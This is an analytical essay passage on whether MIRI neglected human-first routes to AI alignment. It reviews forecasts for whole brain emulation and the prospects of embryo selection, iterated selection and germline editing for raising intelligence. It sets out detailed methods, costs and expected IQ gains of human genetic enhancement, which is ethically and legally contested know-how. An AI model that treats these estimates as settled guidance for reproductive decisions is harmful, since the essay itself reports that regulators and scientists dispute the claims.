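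Another exchange was about hiring Terence Tao, one of the best living mathematicians. MIRI would "absolutely" pay him if he wanted to work on alignment, but its advisers kept saying that money does not attract people at that level to problems that don't interest them. So MIRI badly wanted brilliant people and was thinking about how to recruit existing ones. Enhancement would produce more of them, but they might not be interested in alignment either. One participant mentioned digital uploads and cognitive enhancement, but as things people might choose in a future that had already gone well.

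### The pessimistic essays of 2022

Yudkowsky published his essay "Death with Dignity" on April Fools' Day 2022, but he meant most of it seriously. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, so people should aim to fail with more dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% is worth about as much as raising it from 33% to 50%.

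This way of counting ought to favour plans that are unlikely to work. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AGI had a 15% chance of coming late enough for enhanced children to grow up and work on alignment, and that they then had a 10% chance of solving it. That would add 1.5 percentage points to a chance of survival that Yudkowsky thought was close to zero. Someone who accepted these numbers should have been strongly and publicly advocating embryo selection in 2022.

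The same essay contains a possible reply, Yudkowsky's warning against escaping into a more comfortable world by assuming that something unlikely is true. Each assumption may look harmless, but after a few of them the plan has little to do with the real world. The MIRI staff member who explained the change of strategy gave alignment researchers a similar warning. A plan for enhancement in 2022 had to assume that AGI would come late, the biology would work, regulators would allow it, and the children would want to solve alignment and be able to. MIRI's leaders may have seen this as the kind of plan they were warning against. But nobody at MIRI is on record as applying the warning to enhancement, and a plan to find a new approach to alignment also needed several unlikely things to go right.

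In "AGI Ruin", which followed in June, Yudkowsky argued that an agreement among the leading developers would only postpone the deadline unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. He gave this as a reason people couldn't simply decide not to build AGI, and did not propose campaigning for such a halt.

He also doubted that money could turn established geniuses into good alignment researchers. Most had made their names in fields where it is easy to tell good results from bad, and they might do worse without that feedback. He conceded that very talented people still in their twenties, who had done the reading and were truly interested, had a better chance than most. He was questioning whether brilliance is enough, and that doubt would apply to enhanced people even if AGI were a century away. But his later case for enhancement relies on people who surpass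 the existing geniuses he was discussing, so the two views are compatible.

Soares published a series of posts in the same year. In one, he reviewed other researchers' plans and argued that most missed the hard part of alignment. All the plans were for building or understanding AI, so he didn't criticise human enhancement there. In a post about the pace of research, he argued that some work needs one insight after another, and that adding people cannot make up for lost years. His point was that researchers should stop speeding up AI, though fast emulations could do those years of work in less time, and smarter people might need fewer years.

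In another post, he doubted that a smaller AI disaster would shock governments into action, since the COVID-19 pandemic had not even led them to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. At the end of 2022, both leaders were still publicly pessimistic about the chances of a halt long enough to give a slow route the time it needed.

### What MIRI rejected and what it left out

Shulman (2023) wrote in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* that genetic engineering would take decades to have an effect, and so is relevant only to people betting on long AI timelines. He shared the worry that work on emulation would help somebody build AGI first, but thought emulation looked more promising as something to attempt with early AI's help. Shulman was not speaking for MIRI, and none of the statements by Yudkowsky and Soares described here is as direct.

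Between 2020 and 2022, MIRI gave up its own research programme, partly because it was too slow. Yudkowsky rejected a slow, human-checked route to nanotechnology because stolen AI would get there first, and he dismissed a worldwide halt as implausible. It is fairly safe to infer from these three judgements that MIRI thought breeding smarter researchers would take too long, but it did not say so explicitly.

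Yudkowsky's view of emulation is less clear. In his essay on timelines, he wrote that running an uploaded human might require simulating the brain's chemistry in extra detail. He was also confident that a skilled builder could make a mind as powerful as a human one with less computation than the brain usefully performs. AGI would then need less computing power than an upload, which fits his older view that AGI comes first. But he was arguing about how to forecast AI, and he drew no conclusion about whether emulation was worth pursuing.

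In 2022 a MIRI staff member described a pivotal act that he preferred to destroying all the world's GPUs. Developers would use AGI to build fast, accurate emulations of humans, then run thousands of copies of the best thinkers, who would monitor AI projects worldwide and intervene before anything dangerous happened. He was willing to rely on emulated people, but, as in Arbital's example, somebody would have to align an AGI first.

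MIRI may have discussed all this at length in private. In the first exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky said he had in mind a particular pivotal act that would be easier to align than melting GPUs but was too far outside respectable politics to name. It could have involved uploading people, or it could have been something else. MIRI made no public statement in these years about what it would have done if it had expected AGI in 2100.

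The closest evidence on whether short timelines explain MIRI's rejection of human-first routes concerns a different plan, recruiting thousands of new alignment researchers. In 2022 a reader who favored this plan asked whether MIRI was so sure it would fail because AGI was too close, or because even 5,000 people working for 15 years would probably not get anywhere. A MIRI staff member replied that he didn't know Yudkowsky's view, but that the second explanation sounded more like Yudkowsky. As he understood it, Yudkowsky was more confident that alignment was hard than about when AGI would arrive.

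## Estimates of the time to whole brain emulation, 2008 to 2026

MIRI's leaders do not seem to have published a date for whole brain emulation. By 2020, two forecasts were available from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. One suggested that human emulation should be possible before 2050, and the other gave a median of 2064. If Yudkowsky's median for AGI was about 2040, neither forecast leaves much room for emulation to come first. Scientists have since become much faster at mapping brains, but the forecasts for human emulation have hardly changed. Most of them are also for a model that could not learn, which would be of little use for alignment research.

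### From a dead brain to a running model

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguished emulating a brain from simulating one. A simulation only has to produce the right behaviour, while an emulation has to produce it the way the brain does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

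Building an emulation takes four steps:

1. Preserve and image the brain. Technicians fix it with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice, usually with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain, so the person must already be dead or be willing to die.
2. Trace the connectome, the map of all the neurons and the connections between them. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.
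3. Work out how the neurons behave, including how each type responds to signals and how its connections change with experience.
4. Run the model on a computer, with a simulated body and surroundings.

The main obstacle in the field is working out how neurons behave. Schons points out in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300, and scientists published its wiring diagram in 1986, but nobody has a good working model of it because scientists lack the data to set the model's parameters. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons for a few minutes, and only if the worm can't move.

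Neural activity is much harder to record in larger brains. Researchers can record about a million cells in a mouse, 20 times a second. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce nearly a million times as much data, and the microscopes can't image more than a few millimetres into living tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that researchers will have to infer how neurons in large brains behave from their structure and chemistry, which nobody knows how to do yet. Electron microscopes provide little information about the chemistry, because they show the shape of a synapse, the junction between two neurons, but not which receptor proteins it contains.

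Learning is even harder to emulate. Neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds over milliseconds, but they know less about how synapses strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, or how new ones form over days and weeks. The LessWrong user djbinder notes in a 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, that most feasibility estimates leave out these slower changes. An emulation without them might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories. Because alignment research takes years, an emulated mathematician who couldn't remember earlier work would contribute little to it, even on a very fast computer.

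Slightly wrong learning rules could also change who the emulation is. Antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and sleep deprivation badly impairs memory, while patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. djbinder infers from this that an emulation with small errors in its learning rules would be coherent but would drift away from the original person, much like someone who had taken a drug for years. This is a serious problem for alignment, because people wanted emulations largely for their human values.

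Imaging a synapse in enough detail destroys it, so scientists can't image the same one before and after it learns. They could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, kill them at set times and examine what had changed. Nobody knows how many such measurements an emulation would need, but djbinder estimates that a million would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 to $10 billion.

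### The forecasts of 2008 and 2014

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap after a 2007 workshop in Oxford. They listed eleven levels of detail for modeling a brain, from large functional modules down to quantum mechanics. Most participants thought emulation would need a level of detail between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside each cell. For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power a human brain would take and when $1 million would buy it. They used one trend for ordinary computers and a faster one for supercomputers.

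| What the model includes | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons and their connections | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 2068 | 2033 |
| Concentrations of chemicals in each part | 2087 | 2044 |
| Proteins and gene activity | 2093 | 2048 |

A project with $1 billion could have the hardware 11 to 19 years earlier, which would move even the 2068 date to 2049. "Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if modelling the brain's electrical activity is detailed enough.

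The table only covers hardware, which they expected to be one of the main limits, along with money for large scanning facilities. The faster trend has turned out too optimistic. Schons describes a simulation from 2024, five years after the earliest date in the table, in which researchers at Fudan University in China ran 86 billion simple neurons. It took 14,000 GPUs and ran at 1/120 of real speed. The researchers had extrapolated the wiring from a coarse MRI scan, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the connections it should have had.

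In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) tried to estimate when whole brain emulation would arrive. He assumed this would happen once the hardware, the scanning and the neuroscience were all ready. His program drew a date for each from a range he thought reasonable, took the latest of the three, and repeated this 100,000 times. For scanning, he assumed that serious research would start within 30 years and then take about ten more. He gave the neuroscience a much wider range, because he saw no good way to predict progress on such an open-ended problem.

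Among this model's runs that achieved emulation, the median arrival date was 2064. A quarter of these runs finished before 2053 and another quarter after 2080. Only 2.4% finished before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

An earlier version, which used different data on computer performance, had a median of 2059 and a 10% chance before 2040. Changing the dataset thus cut the chance of success before 2040 by three quarters. The economist Robin Hanson, who has written a lot about emulation, complained in *Computing Cost Floor Soon* that the earlier version assumed computing prices would reach a permanent floor too soon. Sandberg warned readers not to put much trust in the predictions, which mostly combined his own guesses.

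We can still compare this forecast with MIRI's dates. In 2021, Soares thought AGI had an 85% chance of arriving by 2070. On that estimate, if the annual risk is constant, the two dates are independent, and emulation is feasible, emulation comes first about one time in five. Emulations would then still need time to solve alignment. The dates probably aren't independent, because brain scans and neuroscience might also help people build AI, as Yudkowsky argued in 2006. That makes the odds worse, though perhaps not bad enough to explain by themselves why MIRI didn't pursue emulation.

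### Mapping a mouse brain

Schons first heard people seriously discuss emulation in 2023, and remembers finding it absurd. That year the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, had estimated what it would take to map a mouse's 70 million neurons. According to Schons, imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Paying people to correct the tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The whole project might take 17 years.

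He changed his mind after three advances. The oldest is expansion microscopy, in which scientists soak brain tissue in a gel that swells it to about 20 times its size. Synapses are then visible under ordinary light microscopes, and dyes can show which proteins the synapses contain. The nonprofit E11 Bio found a way to give neurons protein barcodes, which make each neuron light up in its own colour so that it is easier to follow. Google released PATHFINDER, a program trained to recognise the shapes of real neurons and reject joins that look wrong, which cuts human proofreading about 80-fold.

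Schons now thinks that researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Later in the same article, he puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions. The higher figure is more plausible, because dividing Wellcome's estimated proofreading cost by 80 still leaves roughly $90 to $260 million before imaging costs. Expansion microscopy may make imaging cheaper, but nobody has yet used it on a whole mouse brain. Both figures are far below the billions that Wellcome expected.

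A slower project at the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. According to the website of the report *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest piece of human brain is about the same size, or 0.00007% of the whole brain.

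A map is also a long way from an emulation. Scientists spent five years digitising all 140,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain. In 2024 a group in Berkeley used the map to build a model and fed simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons. The resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model could reproduce feeding and grooming but not flying, learning or singing, and the group had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere.

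In March 2026 the company Eon Systems demonstrated a model of a fly's brain that controlled a simulated body. According to *The Mousing Problem* (2026), a paper about whether emulated animals could suffer, this was the first time a complete biological connectome had driven a physically simulated body, and mice and humans are the next targets. In the same year djbinder still considered emulating a whole fly out of reach. The two sources may be using different standards. Zanichelli and colleagues define a minimal emulation as one with nearly all the neurons, accurate wiring and different cell types that works on the timescale of single spikes, so an emulated fly that never learns could qualify.

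### Human emulation in the 2040s, or much later

Schons expects a good emulation of a fly or a young fish within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic. The mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would delay human emulation to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. Sandberg's median of 2064 falls between the optimistic and delayed dates for a human, so the forecast has changed little in twelve years, despite faster microscopes and better software.

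Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at today's prices, so his budget for the full emulation assumes that prices will fall. Proofreading one rodent neuron costs about $1,000. To map a human brain for $1 billion, scientists would have to complete the whole process for about one cent per neuron.

Schons also expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers would have to combine data from many brains. Salamon and Shulman had wanted to select and test the people they uploaded, and a MIRI staff member had imagined thousands of copies of the best thinkers. A generic emulation would not have any particular person's training in mathematics. Emulating a particular person is a further problem, and Schons gives no date for solving it.

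He doubts that AI will speed all this up as much as people expect, because the work consists largely of handling brain tissue, and the chemical reactions involved can't be hurried. The long lead time is also partly a result of low investment. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. According to djbinder, spending on the scale of the AI industry would bring the dates forward but probably won't happen before AGI.

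David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, proposed a much faster route. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* links to a discussion of his proposal, describing it as a concrete plan for emulation by 2040. Sandberg's model gave emulation almost no chance of arriving by then. The discussion, *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, included Sandberg and MIRI's Lisa Thiergart, and one topic was whether barcoding neurons would delay the plan. Its organiser considered the plan "huge if true" and was surprised how few people knew about it. In 2024, MIRI expressed a preference for uploading.

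Most researchers still expect AGI to come before emulation, but according to AISafety.info, Hanson believed as of 2024 that emulated people would arrive before other kinds of cheap AGI.

### If AGI comes first

The 2026 memo predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, so it gives emulation little chance of arriving first. It therefore also discusses how soon a superintelligent AI could produce an emulation.

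Even then, scanning a human brain would be an enormous job, because it is about 2,400 times the size of a mouse's. With electron microscopes, the scan would take around 190,000 microscope-years and cost about $100 billion. Expansion microscopy is currently even slower, at about 900,000 microscope-years. Some light microscopes work 56 times as fast as that, but their images aren't sharp enough to trace every neuron. The memo's main estimate for scanning assumes that somebody can combine their speed with the sharpness of the best expansion methods, which nobody has done yet. With that combination, 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year for about $4 billion. The project would need between 1,500 and 4,000 workers at its peak.

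Superintelligent AI could do the tracing and proofreading almost for free, but it would still have to wait for biology. The memo gives these times for the remaining work:

- three to 12 months to learn how neurons change, since each new batch takes one to three months to mature;
- two to four months to scan a mouse, emulate it and check its behaviour;
- two to four months to prepare and scan a human brain, with many more machines working in parallel.

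Most of this has to happen in order. If nearly everything worked the first time, it might take six months, but djbinder thinks more than a year is more realistic. Missing an important molecule in the scan would mean starting again with another brain.

The emulation would then need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips, the kind AI companies use to train and run their models, mainly because the state of 170 trillion synapses takes up so much memory. Running it would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. It could run at up to about five times human speed. Beyond that, the chips would not have enough time to exchange results between steps of the simulation.

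These numbers count heavily against the older hopes for emulation. Arbital's example had fifty researchers running at 10,000 times normal speed, each doing 27 years of thinking in a day. On the memo's middle estimate, fifty emulations would occupy a million chips, cost about $2 million an hour, and take more than five years to do the same amount of thinking. A short W was emulation's great advantage in the inequality L + W < T, and most of that advantage is lost at these speeds, though purpose-built hardware might restore it. Sandberg's model also included many cases in which the neuroscience came last, and by then computers could run huge numbers of emulations at once.

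More time would not remove all of djbinder's doubts about emulation. Developers can inspect an AI's internals far more easily than an emulated brain's, and nobody knows how a person would behave after waking up as software. An inaccurate emulation might be "effectively drunk or insane". These doubts directly challenge Yudkowsky and Soares's idea that humans are "pre-aligned", though they apply that idea to modestly enhanced people, who would keep their own brains and bodies.

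The memo's best case for emulation is a world in which governments halt AI development long enough to build and use emulations. It roughly estimates a chance of about 1% that such a halt happens and that emulations are also useful in it. Even then, spending $100 million before AGI would make emulations arrive only about a week sooner.

### The danger of partial emulations

Even with plenty of time, emulation research might be a mistake. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, by a researcher who had co-written a well-known MIRI paper on logic and probability, accepts that a complete emulation would be worth having, since it would be more or less an AGI with human values, but objects to the partial emulations that would come first. Some of a brain's parts and abilities are much easier to copy than others, so a project would know how to copy some of what makes people intelligent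 long before it could copy a person.

AI companies would quickly use that knowledge. The essay mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where a neuroscientist has talked of discovering the brain's "core algorithm". The essay estimates that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would do harm, and a project that makes any progress will probably get stuck in that range.

A project could avoid the danger by leaving out learning, but it would then produce an emulated person who works for about a minute. The essay compares this to a large language model, which people already have. The knowledge that would make an emulation useful for research would also help somebody build AGI.

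The shortage of data makes the problem worse. Scientists can't record a whole human brain, so they may be tempted to fill the gaps with machine learning, training the missing parts until the model performs well. Each gap filled this way would tend to make the model more capable but less human, because it is easier to find something that works than to find what the human brain does.

People around MIRI had worried about this since at least the 2011 workshop. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, wrote that people concerned about AI, himself included, had traditionally considered emulation before AGI "desirable but unrealistic". They thought it unrealistic for much the same reason, expecting researchers to understand the brain before they could emulate it.

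Byrnes nevertheless defends mapping brains. He thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm. Scientists have been studying it in small samples for years, so a map of a whole brain would add little to the danger. The drives that make people kind or lonely come from elsewhere, from a few thousand small groups of neurons that each do something different. Graduate students carefully describe about ten of these groups a year. At that rate the work would take centuries, and a whole-brain map would show researchers which groups to study first. Byrnes hopes studying them would teach researchers how to give an AI good motives.

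In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne also want to map the deep brain structures involved in reward and social behaviour, which existing maps of mammalian cortex leave out. Neither proposal needs a finished emulation, so both could help even if AGI comes first.

In the comments on the essay, Byrnes agreed that a project able to produce a true human emulation would produce dangerous knowledge first. The essay's author replied that the argument was never mainly about connectomics, and was unsure whether connectome maps alone would help AI developers. They disagreed more deeply about how long anyone can hold AI back. Byrnes thinks an indefinite delay would require shutting down basic AI research worldwide, which he considers extremely unlikely, so he will accept a small risk of speeding up AGI in return for progress on alignment. The essay's author thinks treaties, professional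 norms and social stigma could delay AGI significantly, and so is much less willing to take that risk.

The 2026 memo gives a different reply: the harm is too small to matter. It estimates that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of progress in AI, and that $100 million is about 7% of what the world spends each year on the relevant kind of neuroscience. Multiplying these gives 0.2% of a year, so the money would bring AGI forward by roughly a day, or by four days under less favourable assumptions.

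That is a reasonable answer to somebody deciding whether to make one grant, but it is less convincing as an answer to the essay, which is about a project that gets close to succeeding. Neuroscience has contributed little to AI recently, but the essay's explanation is that neuroscientists haven't yet got very far, and a project close to emulating a person would have got much further. Such a project would also cost far more than $100 million. By the memo's arithmetic, spending $20 billion would bring AGI forward by about five months, even if knowledge from a nearly finished emulation were no more useful to AI developers than ordinary neuroscience.

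The essay allows that a crash programme might be worth trying in one case, where Flourish or a similar company has already worked out the brain's dangerous algorithms but has not yet used them to build a powerful AI. An emulation project would then have few secrets left to give away.

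## Estimates of the time to enhancement by embryo selection and germline editing, 2014 to 2026

Selecting or editing embryos could also produce smarter alignment researchers. This route does not require understanding how the brain works, so it is much less likely than emulation to give AI developers dangerous ideas. Parents in the United States can already pay a company to rank their embryos by predicted intelligence, but even the company estimates a gain of only about seven IQ points. Stronger methods might one day produce people more intelligent than anyone alive, but none works in humans yet, and the children would then need 15 to 20 years to grow up.

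### How embryo selection works

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs in a dish, and the resulting embryos are siblings. A technician takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all very slightly, so a program adds up their estimated effects to give each embryo a polygenic score. The clinic then transfers the embryo with the highest score. Researchers identify helpful variants by observing, in hundreds of thousands of people, that carriers do slightly better on tests, so they don't need to know what a variant does in the brain.

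On average, choosing the best of n embryos raises IQ by

gain = E(n) × s.

Here s is the standard deviation of the polygenic score among siblings, in IQ points. E(n) is the number of standard deviations by which the best of n embryos should beat the average one. Siblings differ less than strangers do, and the variance of the score among them is about half what it is in the population. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so if a score explains a fraction R² of the variation in IQ,

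s = 15 × √(R² / 2).

For example, the 2019 scores explained about 4.3% of the variation, which makes s about 2.2 points. The best of ten embryos should be 1.54 standard deviations above average, so the expected gain is 1.54 × 2.2, or about 3.4 points.

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of embryos and for two better scores. One is the 19% that a company claimed in 2026, and the other is 50%, which is close to the best that anyone hopes for.

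| Embryos | E(n) | Gain if the score explains 4.3% | 19% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.5 | 11.6 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.1 | 15.0 | 24.3 |

Extra embryos soon stop helping much. An eleventh embryo has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than the first ten. After 1,000 embryos, the next has a 1 in 1,001 chance of scoring highest, and if it does, it will probably be only a little better than the previous best. Better polygenic scores also have diminishing returns. The gain grows with the square root of R², the share of variation the score explains, so doubling the gain requires a score that explains four times as much.

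### Predicted gains, from 2014 to 2026

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published the best-known early estimates in their 2014 paper "Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement". They simulated ten million couples and assumed that the relevant spread among siblings was 7.5 points, as in the last column of the table. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports that they found a gain of 11.5 points from choosing one embryo in ten. On the same assumption, choosing one in 100 gives about 19 points. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that ordinary embryo selection would probably not have drastic effects over the next 50 years.

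These figures depended on good scores, which nobody had at the time. In *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, a LessWrong discussion from 2013, Shulman estimated that selecting from ten embryos with the genetic data then available would gain under three points. He expected bigger studies to increase that gain at least several-fold within the decade.

Six years later, the estimated gain had hardly changed. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used the genomes of 919 young Greek men, paired at random as simulated parents, and simulated ten children for each of 500 pairs. The child with the highest polygenic score had a predicted IQ about three points above the average of its siblings. With five embryos, a typical number for one round of IVF, the gain was about 2.5 points.

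Karavani and colleagues also estimated that 1,000 embryos would give only 1.7 times the gain of ten. They used a simplified formula, and the exact values of E(n) give a ratio of 2.1, which is still a small improvement for 990 extra embryos.

Results for individual children also vary widely around the average. In one of their more hopeful examples, the score explains 15% of the variation in IQ and parents of average IQ choose from ten embryos. The chosen child still has about a one in four chance of an IQ below 100. They also tested the method on height, in 28 large families whose children had grown up. The height score explained more than five times as much variance as the IQ score, yet in most of the families the child with the highest score was not the tallest.

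IVF reduces the gain, because the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Branwen (2016) allowed for these losses in a cost-benefit analysis, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, and found that a nominal gain of three points shrank to between 0.4 and 0.7.

Companies now claim much better scores. Nucleus Genomics offers predictions of intelligence alongside tests for some 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*. In September 2026 it announced a model that uses about seven million variants. Its headline figure, reported in Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, is a difference of 14.3 points between the best and worst of ten embryos. The best embryo is 7.2 points above the average one, almost exactly what the formula gives for a score that explains 19% of the variation.

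Nucleus tested the model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, which is a better check than testing it on unrelated people. But nobody has followed children chosen this way to see how intelligent they become. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay, calculates that even the best possible polygenic score of this kind would gain about six IQ points from ten embryos. Nucleus expects a larger gain, so the essay's limit is too low or the company is too optimistic. One person's results on two IQ tests typically differ by about eight points, which is more than the gain the essay calculates.

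Other critics have focused on what companies tell parents. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could identify the embryo that would grow up to have the highest IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had already said that clinics should not offer polygenic screening as a service. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (2026), a study of breast cancer scores, warns that such scores work less well within families and have not been fully tested in embryos. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) describes scientists as divided over the technology.

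The exact number matters little for alignment. Arbital's standard for a useful enhancement excludes an unreliable gain of five points, and seven points isn't much better. If many parents selected embryos this way, people with an IQ above 160 would become several times as common among their children. The world might then get a few more brilliant researchers, but not people a step or two beyond Einstein. Even with a score that explained half of the variation in IQ, selecting from ten embryos would gain less than one standard deviation.

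### Eggs and sperm from stem cells

Most of the stronger methods depend on making eggs and sperm in a laboratory. Scientists turn an adult's blood or skin cells into stem cells, which can become any kind of cell, and then get those to develop into eggs or sperm. A woman could then have hundreds of eggs without the hormone treatment and surgery that normally yield a handful.

In 2016 the biologist Katsuhiko Hayashi turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs, and the resulting pups lived normal lifespans and had healthy pups of their own.

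Conception, a company that works with Hayashi, announced in *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) that it had turned human blood cells into stem cells and grown those into miniature ovaries containing early eggs. The company still has to grow these eggs to maturity, fertilise one and show that the embryo is healthy.

Progress with sperm is similar. According to EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania combined human stem cells with supporting cells from mouse testes and transplanted them into live mice. The human cells reached an early stage of sperm production, and a few began meiosis, the cell division that leads to sperm, but none became mature sperm. Some companies have already moved to commercialise laboratory-made sperm. Delange (2026), in *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of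 in vitro spermatogenesis*, reviews claims to have made human sperm in the laboratory and the safety problems that remain.

If the eggs worked, parents could choose from hundreds of embryos. Branwen expected this to raise IQ by 15 to 30 points in practice. The upper end looks too high for the scores available in 2026, since the table gives only 15 points for a thousand embryos at 19%. He also thought testing each additional embryo beyond a few hundred would not be worth the cost.

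### Repeating the selection

Breeders get much larger changes than this by selecting again in every generation. Human generations are too slow for that, but laboratory-made eggs and sperm could remove the wait. Shulman and Bostrom described the procedure, which they called iterated embryo selection:

1. Read the DNA of a batch of embryos and keep those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, in six months or less.
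3. Fertilise the eggs to make a new batch of embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes add up, and only then start a pregnancy.

Each round starts from the embryos selected in the previous one, so the gains accumulate. Five rounds of choosing one in ten would add nearly 60 points if every round gained 11.5. Real gains would be smaller because scores explain less than that calculation assumes, each round uses up some of the variation, and the scores become less accurate as the DNA is reshuffled. The embryos would also become inbred unless the programme began with many donors, in which case the children would be only distantly related to the people raising them.

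Nobody knows how far this could go. The physicist Stephen Hsu pointed to farm animals whose traits breeders have shifted by dozens of standard deviations. A similar shift in human intelligence would mean an IQ of several hundred. In the 2013 discussion, Shulman warned against taking this literally. Cows that produce enormous amounts of milk would do badly in the wild, so natural selection had not already pushed milk yield that high, whereas it had probably already made the easy gains in human intelligence. Adding even 50 IQ points to the children of bright parents would be enough for the plan that Yudkowsky and Soares later described, if those points reflected as much added ability as they do in the normal range.

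MIRI described repeated selection in 2009 as part of a simple forecasting model, and Shulman did some of his work on the subject as a MIRI research fellow. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), a post announcing his study with Bostrom, said that repeated selection might be the only kind of enhancement, apart from brain emulation, powerful enough to "substantially shift our odds" of getting aligned AI before any other AGI, if AGI came this century.

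But MIRI could not tell whether germline enhancement would help or hurt. Smarter people might be wiser and more likely to get alignment right, but they might also speed up AGI more than alignment, because work on AGI is easier to divide among many people. This is good evidence that in 2013 MIRI did not regard germline enhancement as impossible or obviously too late. Its published concern was that enhancement might do harm, and having more time would not have removed that concern.

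There is no reliable way to take human cells through the whole cycle even once. In the late 2010s, Branwen thought repeated selection was more than ten years away, perhaps decades. He pointed to human cloning, which people had expected to follow soon after the first cloned mammals but which, as far as anyone knows, has never happened.

### Choosing chromosomes, editing and writing DNA

A child gets 23 chromosomes from each parent, each a mixture of that parent's two versions. An ordinary embryo receives some good chromosomes and some bad ones, and their effects mostly cancel out. If a laboratory could pick the better version of every chromosome before fertilisation, the benefits would add up.

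If parents passed on their chromosomes unmixed, always choosing the better one of each pair would give a gain of roughly five times s. With a score that explains 19% of the variation, that is more than 20 IQ points in a single generation. Parents would need to choose from millions of ordinary embryos to match it. Branwen similarly estimated a gain of about two standard deviations, or 30 points. When he wrote, the method existed only in theory, because reading the DNA of a sperm or an egg destroys the cell and nobody could assemble a chosen set of chromosomes.

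Editing changes the DNA directly. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos, but he was trying to change a single gene, and intelligence depends on thousands. Branwen showed that a few edits would add little. A typical variant changes IQ by about 0.2 points. Researchers often can't tell which of several neighbouring variants has the effect, so an edit might have only a 10% chance of changing the right one. If a laboratory can safely make five edits, the expected gain is 5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.1 IQ points.

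At that rate, a gain of 15 points would take 750 edits, or 75 if geneticists knew exactly which variants mattered. In 2019 one group raised the record from about 60 edits in a cell to about 2,600, but it repeated the same edit at many places, whereas raising intelligence would need a different edit at each place. Making hundreds of changes in embryos is also risky, because mistakes are likely and there are few embryos to spare. Editing stem cells in several rounds and keeping only the undamaged ones would be safer. But scientists would then have to turn those cells into eggs, sperm or embryos, which is also the bottleneck for repeated selection.

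Scientists might instead write the whole genome from scratch, choosing the better variant at each site. They have already written a yeast genome from scratch. Branwen guessed from the trend in costs that synthesizing a human genome would cost $10 million to $30 million by about 2035. Nobody knows how to give a synthetic human chromosome all the chemical marks that a working embryo needs.

Cloning, which Wei Dai had suggested, needs no polygenic score. Branwen thought cloning humans would be a modest step beyond cloning other mammals, and expected the clone of an exceptional person to be three or four standard deviations above average. But many countries ban it, and a clone would probably be no smarter than the original. Dai only wanted many more people of that ability, so cloning would have suited his plan better than the later plan, which needs people smarter than existing geniuses.

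### Waiting for the children to grow up

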